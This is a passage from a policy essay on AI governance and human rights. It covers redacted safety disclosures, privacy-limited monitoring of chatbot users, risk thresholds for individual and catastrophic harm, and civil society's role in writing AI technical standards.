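A workable rule would have the developer publish who could be harmed, how severely, what the tests found, what it changed and who is responsible. It could withhold only details that would help someone repeat the harm, such as attack code or laboratory steps. An independent referee would read the full version and approve each redaction for a limited time. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Ninety days is a sensible starting point for redactions about cyberattacks, while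 the referee could keep renewing a redaction about a virus. Officials who suspend a model should also have to show the referee their evidence.

Under this rule, the public has to trust a referee whose evidence it can't see. The review would also take time, and most civil society groups have nobody with the security clearance to take part. Criminals could learn from even a careful summary that a model is worth stealing.

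### Monitoring users without reading everything

Türk asked companies to strengthen automated monitoring of model behaviour, and in the same letter he warned about increasingly powerful surveillance tools. The two concerns conflict because a company often can't tell what its model is doing without processing what users write.

A chatbot might have 100 million users, 100 of whom want help with a biological weapon. Suppose the developer's classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 100,000 people. If staff read every flagged conversation, they would read the private conversations of more than 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous person.

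The developer could add a second automatic check before any person reads a conversation. Suppose this check makes different mistakes from the first, confirms 90 per cent of the dangerous users and clears 99 per cent of the innocent ones. Staff would then read conversations from about 1,000 innocent people and 86 dangerous ones. This would greatly improve privacy, but the system would miss nine more dangerous users.

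Removing names from the stored conversations is not enough, because even an old collection could still identify the people who wrote them. Yang cites research in which language models inferred location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles with up to 85 per cent accuracy, even when the profiles were anonymised.

The law should limit monitoring to a short list of severe dangers. Staff should read only the relevant passages of conversations that both checks have flagged. After, say, 30 days, developers should delete unflagged material that they keep for monitoring. They should not use it for advertising or give police general access to it. This narrow scheme would have a much better chance of passing the legal test for limiting the right to privacy.

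Users also need a way to appeal. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Its software had flagged the pictures as child abuse. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

This rule lets nine users get through, and it also makes it harder to catch an attacker who spreads his questions over several months. A longer storage period would help catch him but would reduce everyone else's privacy. Developers may also have to delay telling a user about an investigation so that he doesn't destroy evidence.

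### Small risks and rights that others can't trade away

Safety engineers usually accept some remaining risk, because no hospital, aircraft or AI model is perfectly safe. The Guiding Principles, however, don't set an acceptable number of victims.

*Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Linis-Dinco, 2026) objects that the OECD's guidance treats AI harms as manageable business risks. The objection is fair when a company knows that its product will harm a particular group, but less convincing when the risk is small, unintended and shared by everyone. An ambulance service, for example, puts pedestrians at slight risk, but few people think it violates pedestrians' rights.

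Germany's Constitutional Court made a similar distinction in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state couldn't treat innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others, even if they would probably have died anyway.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly chance of accidental death of about 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. But a limit for each person isn't enough for AI. If 8 billion people each faced a 1-in-a-million risk, about 8,000 would be expected to die each year. A 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone carries the same individual risk and the same expected number of deaths, but if it happened, nobody would be left to repair the damage or prevent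 the next mistake.

The British regulator therefore also considers large accidents separately. It suggests that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above about 1 in 5,000 a year. An AI standard could combine these ideas in three conditions:

1. A developer must not release a product for a use that it knows will seriously violate the rights of an identifiable group, whatever the benefits to others.
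2. The risk to each person, including people in the most exposed group, must stay below a fixed limit.
3. The risk of a catastrophe must stay below a separate and much stricter limit.

A product's benefits could justify going ahead only if it meets all three conditions. The first condition is close to what participants at the Geneva meeting wanted, according to the Global Network Initiative. They favoured bans or moratoriums on uses fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and pointed out that scale can make an otherwise tolerable use unacceptable, as with mass surveillance.

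Suppose a health chatbot would prevent 1,000 deaths a year but cause 20 deaths among speakers of a language it often misunderstands. Judged only by total deaths, the chatbot should be released, but under the first condition the developer would have to switch off health advice in that language until it fixed the fault.

This could harm the people the rule is meant to protect. If the chatbot would also have saved 30 speakers of that language, switching it off would lead to ten more deaths among them each year. The developer should ask them whether they want a limited service with clear warnings, though a few representatives can't consent for everyone.

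The third condition has a different problem, since nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Regulators would have to use the upper end of a wide range of estimates, so they would sometimes stop a useful model that was safe.

### Human rights in technical standards

A joint system can work only if someone turns rights into requirements that engineers can test. Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) describes what happens when committees leave rights out, including biometric standards without protection against bias and technical designs that make surveillance easier. Some AI standards mention rights but refer only to "applicable legal requirements". A company can then follow the same standard in two countries and give people much weaker protection in one of them.

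ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that also writes technical standards, held a summit in Seoul with South Korea's standards agency in December 2025. The resulting Seoul Statement committed standards bodies to developing inclusive, people-centred AI standards that take human rights into account. This commitment could matter a great deal once laws refer to the standards, but committees still have to write the actual requirements.

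At a discussion in July 2025, the UN human rights office proposed that standards bodies apply the four-step due diligence cycle to their own drafts, according to Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025).

Karen McCabe of the engineering association IEEE acknowledged in the same discussion that it is hard to turn broad principles into measurable requirements. A committee can't test whether a model "respects equality", but it could require a developer to ask the model the same 1,000 health questions in each language it sells in, and to publish how often the model gives dangerous advice in each. Committee members would still have to argue about how large a difference between languages is acceptable.

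Women at the Table, a civil society organisation, ran a broader test of how five language models handle privacy, due process, non-discrimination, social protection and health. Such a test can show that a model gives bad advice about a right, but not whether a government office violates that right when it uses the model.

### Who can afford to take part

A database at Britain's Alan Turing Institute listed more than 250 AI standards under development in 2025. If following one properly takes half a day a week, a full-time specialist can follow ten, and covering them all would take 25 people. Google can pay for that many specialists, but a small disability rights group can't, and it may also have to buy copies of the finished standards.

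A fund supported by standards bodies or developers to pay civil society experts would help them take part, as would letting them join meetings remotely. They should still choose carefully which standards to work on. Florian Ostmann of the Turing Institute advised participants to consider which standards the industry is likely to adopt. A group with one expert would do best to start with standards that a law will soon cite.

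Civil society groups still have to ask some international bodies to include them. In July 2026, ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) asked for meaningful participation in the agency's new AI for Good Global Commission.

Poorer countries also need people who can apply a standard written by others. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) lists trained regulators, judges, auditors and incident responders, as well as tests in local languages. Many governments in Asia and the Pacific lack these, although companies already sell AI systems there. If the standard requires an assessment that nobody in the country can check, the regulator has to accept the developer's word.

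Several countries could share a testing centre. If ten countries each paid for three specialists, the centre would have 30, enough for separate groups on cyberattacks, health advice and local languages. But each government would give up some control over what the centre tested first, and the specialists might leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they were testing.
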